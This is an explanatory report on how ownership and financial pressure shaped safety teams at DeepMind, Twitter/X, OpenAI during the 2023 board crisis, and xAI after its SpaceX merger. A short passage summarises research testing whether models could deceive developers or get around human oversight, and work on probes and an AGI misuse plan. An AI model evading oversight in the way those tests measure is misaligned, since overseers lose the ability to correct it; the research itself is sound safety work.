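Alex Turner, a safety researcher at DeepMind, resigned over the deal. *Why I Left Google DeepMind* describes how he lobbied senior colleagues, proposed a framework that nobody evaluated, and heard managers insist that Google would not give in. After Google signed, Hassabis maintained that its principles had not changed. Turner is a strong critic of the deal, but his account shows that a safety researcher had little formal power to contest it and had to resort to messaging executives and arranging a lunch.

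It is less clear that Google's ownership was the cause, because OpenAI has no parent company and signed a similar contract. Independence did allow Anthropic, which also has no parent company, to refuse, and the Pentagon then told the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products.

On 5 August 2026 Hassabis stopped running DeepMind day to day. Koray Kavukcuoglu, its chief technology officer and a colleague since its early days, took over and reports to Pichai. In *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it*, Constantin (2026) describes the change as a shift of leadership away from London. In Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Hassabis wrote that he had "total confidence in Koray" and would keep advising him and working with Pichai on AGI strategy.

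When Kavukcuoglu took over, Gemini 3.5 Pro was months late, competitors had released stronger models, and several leading researchers had left, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). He may care about safety as much as Hassabis does, but Hassabis was the founder who had negotiated the promises of 2014, and for twelve years much of DeepMind's independence had depended on his standing with Google's leaders.

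### The transfer of the responsibility team

Later that month, Google told a responsibility team of about 90 people that it would move from DeepMind to the global affairs department, which handles lobbying and public policy. Erin Woo of the Wall Street Journal broke the story after seeing an internal email, according to Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026). The team tests whether Google's models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and studies how chatbots affect users psychologically. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that the move was part of a reorganisation planned for early September.

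Members of the team told managers that they would lose independence and see less of what the Gemini developers were building. Some asked to join research groups that were staying in DeepMind, but managers turned them down. *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, published by Blueprint for Free Speech, a charity that supports whistleblowers, lists access to the models and the ability to detect threats among the staff's concerns. Google replied that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would help them shape safety across all its models and products.

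Google's argument has some merit. Banks keep risk managers out of the trading departments they supervise, because someone who reports to the head of trading will find it hard to say no. Similarly, a testing team outside DeepMind could be freer to criticise Gemini. A central team could also check products that other parts of Google build.

But a bank's risk managers have a right to see the trades, and many can block them. No report of the transfer mentions a new power to delay a model or a guarantee of access. Global affairs also has an interest in the results, because its job is to persuade governments that Google's products are safe, and a finding that Gemini could help someone make a weapon is awkward for it.

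Google gave the opposite reason for its 2024 move, saying it wanted responsibility staff near the people building the models. It had also tried the 2026 arrangement before, in 2022, when it put another ethics team, RESIN, into the compliance unit of global affairs. *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* reports that some members feared they would end up protecting Google more than its customers. Google later divided the team.

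The change may be smaller than it looks. Stanford University's undated profile *Tom Lue* describes Lue as DeepMind's vice-president for frontier AI global affairs and says he oversees its legal, policy, and frontier safety and governance teams, so safety governance and public policy already had the same boss inside DeepMind. Three months after the transfer, it is too early to tell whether the testers have lost access. The best evidence would be whether they still receive new models early enough for a bad result to change the launch.

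### What Google supplied

DeepMind's technical safety researchers have fared better than its governance arrangements. Their main group, which works on AGI safety and alignment, reported in August 2024 that it had grown by 39 per cent in 2023 and by another 37 per cent so far in 2024, which nearly doubled its size in about 20 months. The group remains a small part of a company with about 6,000 employees.

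Google does not publish how much computing power the group uses, but the group's papers show it can work with the company's strongest models and sometimes change them. In 2025 the group was studying sparse autoencoders, a tool meant to break a model's internal activity into parts people can understand. The researchers tested whether the tool could detect harmful requests. It did worse than a linear probe, a much simpler method that trains a small classifier to recognise a pattern in the model's internal activity. The group published this disappointing result and cut back its work on autoencoders.

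Kramár and colleagues then found in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) that probes trained on short texts often failed on very long ones. They designed versions that worked better on long texts and used what they had learned to put probes into the public version of Gemini. An independent research group could have done the first experiment on a freely available model, but only a group inside Google could have put the method into Gemini.

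Other work from 2025 dealt with models that might deceive their developers. Phuong and colleagues built five tests of whether a model could get around human oversight and eleven tests of how well it understood its own situation. None of the leading models they tested showed a worrying level of either ability. The company also published a 145-page plan for preventing misuse of AGI and stopping it from pursuing its own goals.

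Researchers could still publish tests of dangerous abilities and a failure in their own programme, so the 2025 rules evidently did not end safety publishing. The reported disputes involved comparisons with competitors, where bad results could lose Google customers.

### How DeepMind scores

| Outcome | Result under Google | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Survival of the team | Good for technical research; mixed for testing and governance, which Google has moved repeatedly | High |
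| People and computing power | More researchers and access to the strongest models; share of computing power unknown | Medium |
| Release authority | No independent veto has been made public, and product pressure has grown | Low, because decisions are private |
| Freedom to publish | Narrower than before 2023, though still substantial for technical safety work | Medium |

Google kept the safety work that made its models better or safer to sell, and gave up little control. Each time outsiders or DeepMind's leaders sought a lasting check on Google's decisions, the arrangement was secret, ended early or never began. The Ethics Board could in theory still take control of an AGI, but Google has not said whether the 2014 agreement remains in force.

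Some of this would probably have happened without Google. OpenAI also published less about its models as competition increased. An independent DeepMind would have needed billions of dollars from another investor, who might have demanded products sooner than Google did. Google let DeepMind operate as a research lab for nine years before merging it with Google Brain, longer than most investors would wait.

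DeepMind was also in a stronger position than a lab in a crisis would be. Its founders chose to sell during a boom, when Facebook had shown interest too, and they could ask for an ethics board because they were free to walk away. Even so, Google reduced DeepMind's independence during some of Google's most profitable years.

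## What happened to Twitter's ethics and trust-and-safety teams after the 2022 takeover?

Google could afford to leave DeepMind alone for years, but money was short from the first day of Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter. Musk closed the roughly $44 billion deal on 27 October 2022 and renamed the company X the following year. Twitter used machine-learning systems to select which posts hundreds of millions of people saw. It employed a small group to study those systems and a much larger one to deal with abuse.

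### The teams before the sale

Rumman Chowdhury, a data scientist, led Twitter's small Machine Learning Ethics, Transparency and Accountability group. The group looked for ways the company's own algorithms treated people unfairly and published what it found.

One project tested the model Twitter used to crop photo previews. The model predicted which part of a picture people would look at first, and Twitter cropped the preview around that point. In October 2020 users complained that the model treated some people worse than others. Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) reported that in the team's tests the model favoured women over men by 8 per cent and white people over Black people by 4 per cent, compared with an even split. Twitter cut back its use of the model and concluded that people should crop their own pictures.

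For a week in the summer of 2021, the team then let anyone examine the cropping code for more faults and compete for five cash prizes. Tech Brew's *Twitter just led the first-ever "bug bounty" for AI bias* (2021) put the total prize money at $7,000. The winner found that the model was biased toward slim, young, light-skinned faces, according to Platformer's *How Twitter got research right*.

The most ambitious study relied on a decision Twitter had made years earlier. When it began using machine learning to rank posts in 2016, it kept a random 1 per cent of users on the old feed, which showed the newest posts first. Huszár, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, compared this control group with a sample of users who had the ranked feed. For any set of tweets, they calculated:

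amplification = (share of ranked-feed users who saw the tweets ÷ share of control users who saw them) − 1

A result of zero means ranking made no difference, and 100 per cent means it doubled the audience. The researchers calculated this figure for 3,634 legislators' accounts in seven countries. In six of the countries, ranking helped the main right-wing party more than the main left-wing one. The gap was widest in Canada, where the Conservatives gained 167 per cent and the Liberals 43 per cent. In Germany the difference was not statistically significant.

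The study did not explain the gap. It found no detectable link between individual politicians' amplification and their party, so the difference appeared only in each party's combined audience. Members of the control group saw posts that their friends had found through the ranked feed, which probably made the measured effects too small. Even so, no outsider could have run the experiment, and Twitter published the result although it was bound to cause the company trouble.

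Trust-and-safety staff wrote the rules on hate speech, harassment and spam, removed posts, suspended accounts and investigated organised manipulation. Contractors read most of the reported posts. Trust and safety's closest equivalents at an AI lab are the people who build filters and ban abusive users, while Chowdhury's team was more like the researchers who look for faults in a lab's own models.

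### Debt and lost advertising

Musk paid for part of the purchase with about $13 billion of loans, which became Twitter's debt rather than his own. Twitter's interest bill rose from about $50 million in 2021 to more than $1 billion a year. The company had already lost money in 2021.

Advertising had brought in about $4.5 billion that year, roughly 90% of revenue. Within days of the sale, large advertisers including General Motors and General Mills paused their spending. Musk said in early November that Twitter was losing more than $4 million a day. The following July he said that advertising revenue had fallen by about half and that the company was still spending more cash than it took in.

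Losing half its advertising revenue would have cost Twitter about $2.2 billion a year, perhaps twice the interest on its debt. Some advertisers left because they feared their brands would appear beside abusive posts, so cutting moderation could make Twitter's shortage of money worse.

### The cuts

The ethics team was among the first that Twitter cut. Chowdhury posted that she had lost access to her work email the night before the main layoffs, and Gizmodo found posts from about half a dozen of her colleagues saying they had lost their jobs too. VentureBeat reported that Twitter had dismissed the entire team. Amnesty International USA (2022) condemned the reported dismissal of the human rights team in the same week.

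On 4 November Twitter laid off about half of its workforce, but Yoel Roth, the head of trust and safety, said that his department had lost only about 15 per cent of its people. He resigned six days later. The chief privacy, information security and compliance officers also resigned that week. In mid-November Musk told the remaining employees to commit in writing to a "hardcore" Twitter or leave, and many left.

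Twitter then dropped about 4,400 of its 5,500 contractors, including many moderators, according to press reports. On 12 December it dissolved its Trust and Safety Council, a group of about 100 outside organisations that had advised the company without pay since 2016. Like the reviewers of DeepMind Health, the council had no legal right to continue.

The best figures come from Australia, where the online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, can order companies to answer questions. Its *Report reveals the extent of deep cuts to safety staff* summarised X's answers, which compare staffing before the sale with staffing in May 2023.

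| Group | Reduction |
|---|---|
| All trust-and-safety staff | 30% |
| Trust-and-safety engineers | 80% |
| Moderators employed directly | 52% |
| Public policy staff worldwide | 78% |
| Public policy staff in Australia | 100% |

The 30 per cent total probably understates the effect of losing engineers, because they build and repair the tools that every moderator uses. X also told the regulator that it had no full-time staff dedicated to addressing hateful conduct.

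These figures conflict with the earlier reports about contractors. The commissioner's full report listed 2,613 contract moderators before the sale and 2,305 in May 2023, a fall of 12 per cent. But if Twitter had dropped 4,400 of its 5,500 contractors, it would have had at most 1,100 left in all roles. Either the press reports were wrong, or X rehired contractors or counted them differently.

The sources also seem to disagree about how many banned accounts X reinstated. X said 6,103, while press reports put the number above 62,000. The commissioner understood X's figure to cover only Australia. X's answers call for some caution in any case, because several it gave by the deadline were wrong, irrelevant or seriously incomplete.

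### Effects on users

X told the commissioner that its typical response had become 20 per cent slower for reports of hateful tweets and 75 per cent slower for reports of hateful private messages. Losing so many moderators and engineers would be expected to cause such delays, though X was changing much else at the time.

The effect on hate speech is harder to establish. Hickey, Fessler and colleagues (2025), in *X under Musk's leadership*, collected short random samples of English-language posts from each day between January 2022 and June 2023. They searched for slurs and used an automated scorer to discard posts that were probably harmless. When they checked 100 of the remaining posts by hand, 91 were clearly hateful.

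The weekly number of hateful posts was about 50 per cent higher after the sale, while ordinary posts rose by 8 per cent. Without the worst week, which followed a controversy over a beer advertisement featuring a transgender woman, the increase was 44 per cent. Posts with transphobic slurs rose most, by 260 per cent.

Musk had said that people were seeing less hate speech, and X's policy was to leave more of it up but show it to fewer users. The researchers had no data on views from before the sale, so they used likes instead. Total likes on hateful posts rose by 70 per cent, which is hard to reconcile with Musk's claim. But the average hateful post received only 13 per cent more likes, so most of the increase came from a rise in the number of hateful posts. For comparison, the paper gives the rise in likes on ordinary posts as 4 per cent in one place and 24 per cent in another.

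Musk's staff cuts cannot explain the whole increase, because hate speech began to rise just before he took control. Users may have expected looser rules, and a US election was approaching. Hickey and colleagues did not claim that any decision at X caused the rise, but they found that it lasted for months and that X had not reduced the activity of fake accounts, despite Musk's promise to do so.

### What outsiders could no longer check

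The same researchers lost access to X's data midway through the study. They had been collecting 25 minutes of posts a day but had only five for 2023. X ended free access to its data that year and priced large-scale access far beyond most university budgets. It also sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that had published critical research. A judge dismissed the case in March 2024, writing that it was about punishing the group for its speech.

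Researchers can still study X from outside, but they can answer fewer questions. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024) describes a test in which researchers set up dummy accounts before the 2024 presidential election and recorded what X recommended to them. Accounts that followed a few partisan users soon saw mostly like-minded posts. The researchers compared left-leaning and right-leaning accounts with politically balanced ones. All of these accounts had ranked feeds, so unlike Twitter's own study, the test could not measure the effect of ranking against an unranked feed.

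In May 2023 X left the European Union's voluntary code of practice on disinformation, under which platforms promised to limit false information and report on their progress. X was still bound by the EU's Digital Services Act, which also sets rules on transparency. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under the act, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. X is challenging the fine, and the US government is joining the case on its side, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

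### The order Musk inherited

The strongest constraint on the new owner was a new Federal Trade Commission (FTC) order that Twitter had accepted in May 2022, five months before he arrived. Twitter had asked users for phone numbers and email addresses to protect their accounts, then also used them to target advertisements. It agreed to pay $150 million as well as accept the order, which runs until 2042, according to EPIC, a privacy group.

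The FTC order dealt with privacy and security, not hate speech or research ethics. It required Twitter to assess the risks of each new product before launch and put safeguards in place. An outside assessor had to examine the company's privacy and security programme every two years, and the FTC could demand documents and testimony. A similar order for an AI lab might require it to test each model for safety before releasing it.

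Much of what is known about the months after the takeover comes from testimony the FTC obtained under this order. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Opposition to X Corp.'s Motion for Protective Order* (2023) quotes former executives who said that, after the departures, nobody was responsible for about half of the company's security controls and 37 per cent of its privacy controls. The government was arguing against X, and these witnesses had left the company, but they testified under oath about systems they had run.

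Musk launched a paid verification service, Twitter Blue, in November 2022. Twitter had a legal duty to review new products, but no one at the company had the power to make Musk wait. The former chief privacy officer testified that the privacy and security review did not follow the normal process because the product team was moving so fast. Security staff warned that people would buy badges to impersonate others, and the company did not act on some of their advice. Impersonators appeared at once, including a fake account for the drugmaker Eli Lilly that announced free insulin, and Twitter suspended the service the next day.

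The order worked better when employees used it themselves, which depended on experienced people still working there. In December Musk told staff to give an outside journalist "full access to everything at Twitter". Longtime security employees feared that this would violate the order, so they arranged for colleagues to look things up for the journalist instead. MediaPost's *Twitter Staff Defied Musk To Protect Users' Privacy, FTC Says* reported that Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, later concluded that the employees had taken appropriate steps to protect users.

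The outside assessor, the accounting firm Ernst & Young, resigned in February 2023 before producing a report. X had repeatedly told the firm that nobody was available to help, and the firm's main contact at X changed six times in two months. X blamed the FTC and had some evidence for this, because the firm's partner testified that officials had suggested what they expected the assessment to find. X asked a court to end or change the settlement and to stop the FTC from questioning Musk.

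In *Order re Motion for Protective Order and Relief from Consent Order* (2023), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused to release X from its duties because they came from the FTC's own order, which the court had no power to lift. In 2024, an Australian judge ruled that X had to answer a notice the eSafety Commissioner had sent to Twitter, rejecting X's argument that it was not obliged to because Twitter had since merged into X and ceased to exist.

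X made that argument again in May 2026, this time to the FTC. X wrote in its *Petition to Reopen and Set Aside* (X Corp., 2026) that the order applied to "a company that no longer exists" and had cost it close to $17 million, which is less than 2 per cent of one year's interest on the takeover debt. X added that it had never violated the order and that a new assessor had found no material failure to comply. But that assessment covered May 2023 to May 2025, so it provides little evidence about the chaotic first months after the takeover.

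The Federal Trade Commission (2026) invited public comments in June on the petition to scrap its order. Twelve states supported X and privacy groups opposed it, according to MediaPost's *Musk Petition To Scrap FTC Order Draws Mixed Responses* (2026). Three Democratic senators urged the commission to keep the order. Although Musk could not cancel the order by buying the company, later commissioners can cancel it.

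### Debt or the owner's views?

Debt explains much of the size and speed of the layoffs. Twitter owed more than $1 billion a year in interest while its income was collapsing, and the former security chief blamed "cost-cutting pressure" for unfinished privacy work. Some cuts would have come anyway. Twitter's previous managers had reportedly planned to cut almost a quarter of the staff, and Meta, which had not changed owners, laid off 11,000 people that November, including a 50-person machine-learning research team.

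Other decisions saved little or no money. The advisory council was unpaid, the ethics team cost very little compared with the interest bill, and letting banned users return did not cut the payroll. Musk had promised looser moderation before he bought the company, and X's petition describes open discourse as one of his first priorities. In remarks published by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2023), Chowdhury said that people mistook her team's scientific work for part of a "woke liberal agenda".

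The most likely explanation is that debt made deep cuts unavoidable and Musk's views helped decide what was cut. These causes are hard to separate because Musk chose to borrow the money and some of his decisions drove advertisers away. He was also the company's only director, so no board could overrule him, a freedom few buyers of an AI lab would have.

An AI lab's safety team would therefore have to worry about a buyer's opinions as well as its finances. A buyer with enough money to fund alignment research could still close the team because its executives thought the work was misguided or political. Staff who deal with misuse would probably be safer. Twitter kept most of its trust-and-safety workforce, by its own count, but none of its ethics team.

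In March 2025 Musk merged X with xAI, an AI developer he already controlled.

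## How close did OpenAI come to being absorbed by Microsoft in November 2023?

As Twitter's only director, Musk could do as he liked with its safety staff. OpenAI's founders had tried to prevent that kind of control by putting the company under a non-profit board that had no duty to investors and could dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, at any time. The board dismissed him on Friday 17 November 2023. Over the weekend Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor and supplier, prepared to hire the whole staff, and by Tuesday night the board had agreed to take Altman back.

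Much of the detail comes from a lawsuit in which Musk accused OpenAI of abandoning its mission and Microsoft of helping. A jury rejected the lawsuit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The witnesses testified under oath, but many had money or a reputation at stake, and Musk's side chose many of the published documents to support his case.

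### A charity that ran on Microsoft's computers

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity funded by donations. By 2019 its leaders needed more money than donors would give, so they created a subsidiary that could sell stakes to investors and pay staff partly in rights to future profits. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, explains that the directors' legal duty was still to the charity's purpose. Investors could not vote the directors out, and usually only a fellow director or the state attorney general can sue a charity's directors for neglecting their duty. OpenAI replaced this structure in 2025.

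The subsidiary also capped investors' profits at up to 100 times their investment. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, wrote in 2019 that the cap was larger than 90 per cent of public companies, so she doubted that it was "terribly constraining".

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, according to Quartz (2026). It received a commercial licence to OpenAI's technology and supplied the company's computing power. Microsoft had no seat on the board, but the 2019 agreement let it block major decisions, including any merger or dissolution. GeekWire found in the court files that it had this power because it had provided 85 per cent of the outside partners' money. Altman told an interviewer in 2023 that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off its servers.

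Microsoft also depended on OpenAI. According to GeekWire's report from the trial, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that the company could not afford to build separate supercomputers for OpenAI and its own researchers, and had in effect outsourced much of its core AI development. He therefore had a strong reason to keep OpenAI's researchers working with Microsoft, whoever employed them.

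### The five days

On Thursday 16 November, four of OpenAI's six directors signed a document dismissing Altman and naming the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, as interim chief executive, according to The Verge Today (2026). The four were Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and three directors who did not work at the company: Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. The other two directors were Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president.

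The directors told Altman at noon on Friday that he was fired, and announced that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". Murati had warned Microsoft 10 to 15 minutes before Altman found out. The directors also removed Brockman from the board, and he and the head of research, Jakub Pachocki, resigned within hours. Many other employees told Altman and Brockman that they would leave too.

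By Saturday evening, about 32 hours after the dismissal, Microsoft's lawyers had drawn up the papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc. (Responsible Artificial Intelligence), and could file them as soon as the state office opened on Monday. Microsoft estimated that taking on OpenAI's staff would cost roughly $25 billion, enough to match their pay and unvested equity. That was nearly twice what Microsoft had invested in OpenAI, and about $35 million for each of the roughly 700 employees.

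On Sunday the directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch. That night Nadella announced that Microsoft was ready to hire Altman, Brockman and their colleagues.

On Monday, nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and Brockman and then resigned, according to Fan and Nguyen's *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (2025). The employees wrote that Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone. Particle News' *Musk and Altman Trade New Blows* gives a later count of roughly 738 signatures, so the workforce must have been somewhat larger than 700. Murati signed first, and Sutskever, who had told Altman he was fired, also signed, according to 中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), an article about Karen Hao's history of OpenAI.

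On Tuesday Altman negotiated over a new board while exchanging messages with Nadella and two other Microsoft executives about candidates. OpenAI announced his return that night. The new directors were Bret Taylor, a former chairman of Twitter, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. D'Angelo stayed on. Altman and Brockman returned to their jobs but not to the board, which Altman rejoined in 2024.

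### The share sale

Staff could lose a lot of money in the crisis. OpenAI was about to let them sell some of their stakes at a price that valued the company at more than $80 billion. SemiAnalysis' *Microsoft Swallows OpenAI’s Core Team*, published during the crisis, estimated that each key employee's stake would be worth $10 million or more, and assumed the sale would no longer happen. Outside investors were pulling out, and some considered valuing their OpenAI holdings at zero.

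Microsoft's offer made signing the letter much less risky. The sale could go ahead if the directors gave in, and employees could expect Microsoft to make up much of what they had lost if the directors refused. The sale went ahead in February 2024 at a valuation of $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before.

### The call to Anthropic

That weekend the directors also considered putting OpenAI under a competitor's leadership. In sworn testimony from October 2025 (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*), Sutskever described a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He did not know which side had approached the other. On a call with the board that included Dario and Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's leaders were excited about the idea but raised practical obstacles. The talks ended almost immediately.

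Sutskever opposed the merger. He remembered the other directors as "a lot more supportive", and Toner as the most supportive. Toner publicly called this part of his account false. According to the Marketing AI Institute, she denied arranging the call and disputed his memory of the other directors' views. At the 2026 trial, she agreed that the board had discussed both a merger and making Dario Amodei chief executive of OpenAI. Lopatto (2026) reported that she thought it "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options".

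Sutskever said he did not know what the obstacles to a merger with Anthropic were. Microsoft's right to block it must have been a major obstacle, because Nadella would have had to let the managers of Anthropic, which Google and Amazon financed, run the company he relied on for AI. The directors might have been able to appoint Amodei without a merger, but he would have taken over a company whose staff wanted Altman.

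That weekend, a merger with Anthropic was the only option that would have given OpenAI's work to another lab founded on safety. A lab that gives an investor a veto over mergers may later be unable to choose which company rescues it.

### How near it came

By Monday morning Microsoft had a legal plan, a budget and a public offer, and almost all of OpenAI's staff had signed a letter threatening to accept it. If the directors had held out, many employees would probably have moved to Microsoft. Signing the letter was easier than changing employers, though, and some of them would have had offers from other labs.

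Neither Nadella nor Altman seems to have wanted Microsoft to absorb OpenAI. Nadella said in his deposition that hiring the staff "was definitely not my preferred thing", but that it would be worse to see them go to competitors. According to Courthouse News, he testified that he wanted to stop Altman and Brockman from starting a new company or working for Google or Musk. The existing arrangement was cheaper for Microsoft. It was also legally safer, as Fortune (2023) pointed out that week, since Microsoft held only a minority stake in the subsidiary and competition regulators had little to object to.

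Nadella denied demanding Altman's reinstatement, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, but Microsoft's offer put pressure on the board without such a demand. Toner testified that the offer "changed the calculus for us" because it made the threat of a mass departure far more credible and gave Altman more leverage, according to California Insider's *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership With OpenAI*.

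### What would have moved

The result would have resembled a licence-and-hire deal, except that Microsoft already had the licence and OpenAI's board had not agreed to anything.

| | At Microsoft | Left at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| People | Everyone who accepted a job, including safety researchers | The directors and anyone who refused |
| Models | The right to use existing models under Microsoft's licence | Ownership of the models |
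| Mission | Whatever Microsoft chose to adopt | The charity's purpose and the directors' duty to it |
| Safety promises | Any that Microsoft made afresh | OpenAI's pledge of computing power for safety research |
| Money | About $25 billion for staff | No known payment to the charity |

The charity would have lost most of its value without selling anything. In an ordinary sale, the directors could have asked for a price, or for conditions like those DeepMind's founders obtained from Google. But Microsoft would have negotiated with each employee separately instead of with the directors.

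OpenAI would also have lost control over the technology that concerned its founders most. It had excluded artificial general intelligence from its commercial licences so that the benefits would go to the charity and the rest of humanity instead of investors. But the exclusion covered only what OpenAI built. If the same researchers had built artificial general intelligence while working for Microsoft, it would ordinarily have belonged to Microsoft.

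OpenAI had promised computing power to a team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, that worked on how people could keep control of AI systems much more capable than themselves. If the team had moved to Microsoft, which owned the data centres, it could have received more, but Microsoft would not have been obliged to keep OpenAI's promise. Staying at OpenAI did not secure the computing power either. Leike resigned in May 2024, saying that management had no intention of providing it, according to Fortune (2024).

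A check on releases would also have become weaker. The two companies' joint safety committee, which reviewed new versions of OpenAI's models, was already under strain. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of the reporter Keach Hagey's account, Altman told OpenAI's board in winter 2022 that the committee had approved three changes to GPT-4, its strongest model, when it had approved only one. Microsoft had also tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval. If the staff had moved, Microsoft would have employed both companies' representatives on the committee, and no charity's board would have overseen them.

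Nadella promised Altman in a public message that the new group would be "an independent entity within Microsoft", and gave GitHub and LinkedIn as examples of businesses that had kept their own culture after Microsoft bought them. DeepMind's founders had a stronger assurance, a signed agreement with Google, and still lost much of their independence.

### Why the directors gave way

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* blames a gap in the design of OpenAI's governance. The founders worried about shareholders who cared only for profit, so they kept them away from the board. But they also gave stakes in future profits to staff and Microsoft, and OpenAI could not function without either. The chapter calls them "superstakeholders". They had no power to remove a director, but together they could leave the directors running a company with no staff.

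That week's events fit this explanation well, though money was not the only motive. Pachocki and others resigned on Friday, before Microsoft offered them anything. Sutskever testified that he was not worried about losing his stake. Murati said she feared the company would fall apart, and she pressed the directors to explain the dismissal more fully, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*. The staff's motives mattered less to the directors than the fact that nearly all the staff could leave at once and be paid for it.

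The directors also made mistakes unrelated to the company's structure. Sutskever had written them a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Most of its screenshots came from Murati, and he did not check her accounts with the other people involved. He told the lawyers that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". The directors did not hear Altman's or Brockman's side before acting, and they gave Murati less than a day to prepare. Nadella testified that he never received a specific explanation. He called the directors' handling of it "amateur city". Sutskever himself described the process as rushed and the board as inexperienced.

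Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but waited until most of the board was not obviously friendly with him. He thought that if Altman heard of the discussions, he would "find a way to make them disappear". This fear would explain why the directors consulted so few people beforehand, but they could still have prepared a detailed statement for Friday afternoon. Sutskever had not expected staff to feel strongly about the removal either way.

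The directors had the legal authority to dismiss Altman, but they needed the staff's cooperation to make the decision last, and they did almost nothing to win it. A better explanation might have persuaded some employees to stay, but Microsoft would still have owned the computers and been able to afford to hire everyone.

The crisis was also an imperfect test of safety governance, because the directors acted over Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, not to stop a particular model. Employees might have reacted differently to evidence that a model was dangerous, but they might not have, since those who signed the letter rejected the argument that OpenAI was moving too fast.

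### Did the board save OpenAI's independence?

On a kinder view, the directors gave up their seats to keep Microsoft from absorbing OpenAI. Executives had warned them that the company would be destroyed without Altman and that this would be contrary to its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that allowing the company to be destroyed could be consistent with the mission. Fortune (2023) reported that she later defended this view.

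Her argument makes sense if closing a reckless lab would slow dangerous work. But Microsoft was offering to employ the same people, with the same computers, to do much the same work without the charity controlling them. If the directors had refused to give in, they would have kept their legal control over OpenAI but lost their influence over the people who built its models. They also gained something by giving in, since the charity kept formal control, D'Angelo stayed on the board, and the new board ordered an outside investigation of the dismissal.

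Microsoft still had a say in who joined the new board. Nadella rejected two candidates, Diane Greene and Bing Gordon, because of their ties to competitors, according to GeekWire's *‘Strong, strong no’*. None of the people he suggested had a background in safety, and he testified that he did not think safety was the problem. One of his suggestions, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, later became a director. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called Summers "too risky", but Summers joined anyway. Nadella said the board could have ignored his advice.

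OpenAI escaped absorption, but its new directors had reason to hesitate before challenging Altman or Microsoft. Fortune concluded that week that financial interests had prevailed and that OpenAI would move further from its "safety-first roots".

### If money had been the problem

OpenAI's crisis began with a dispute about its chief executive, at a time when investors were eager to buy its shares. In a crash, the staff would have less leverage. Their stakes would be worth less, fewer competitors would be hiring, and a large firm would be unlikely to set aside $25 billion to match their pay. They could still threaten to leave together, but the threat would be weaker if they had nowhere to go. A supplier would probably have even more leverage than Microsoft did, because the lab would also be short of cash.

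Microsoft offered jobs to everyone at OpenAI, including safety researchers, at a time when it could afford to hire them all and needed to keep them from joining rivals. A buyer with less money, dealing with frightened employees, could be more selective about whom it hired. Like Microsoft in 2023, it would not need the permission of the lab's board to hire them.

OpenAI's directors were able to end their crisis in five days by reversing the decision that had caused it, but directors don't have that option when their lab has run out of money.

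## What happened when xAI was folded into SpaceX?

xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, was spending far more than it earned when Musk announced on 2 February 2026 that his rocket company, SpaceX, had acquired it. The deal is the closest thing so far to a rescue of a leading AI developer, although Musk controlled both companies before and after it. OpenAI, by contrast, had plenty of money throughout its crisis.

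xAI had itself absorbed X in 2025, so SpaceX took on a chatbot, a social network and the debts of both. The deal valued xAI at $250 billion, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026). Curry (2026), in *Six xAI Co-Founders Exit Amid Grok Controversy, SpaceX Merger*, put the combined company at $1.25 trillion. Neither figure shows what an independent buyer would have paid, because Musk was on both sides of the deal.

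### Was it a lifeline?

Before selling shares to the public in June 2026, SpaceX published accounts for its AI business, which combines xAI and X. The figures below come from SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Most capital spending went on chips and data centres.

| | 2024 | 2025 | January to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $2.6 billion | $3.2 billion | $0.8 billion |
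| Operating loss | $1.6 billion | $6.4 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Capital spending | $5.6 billion | $12.7 billion | $7.7 billion |

In 2025 the business spent about $14 billion more than it brought in, not counting interest, depreciation and other non-cash costs. The gap was more than $8 billion in the first quarter of 2026, though two of those three months came after the deal, when xAI could draw on SpaceX's money.

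X brought in most of the revenue. On its own, xAI lost $1.46 billion on revenue of $107 million in the quarter ending in September 2025, according to internal documents described in Inshorts' *xAI loss widens to $1.46 billion as AI costs rise sharply*. Reuters could not verify those figures, and xAI dismissed the report.

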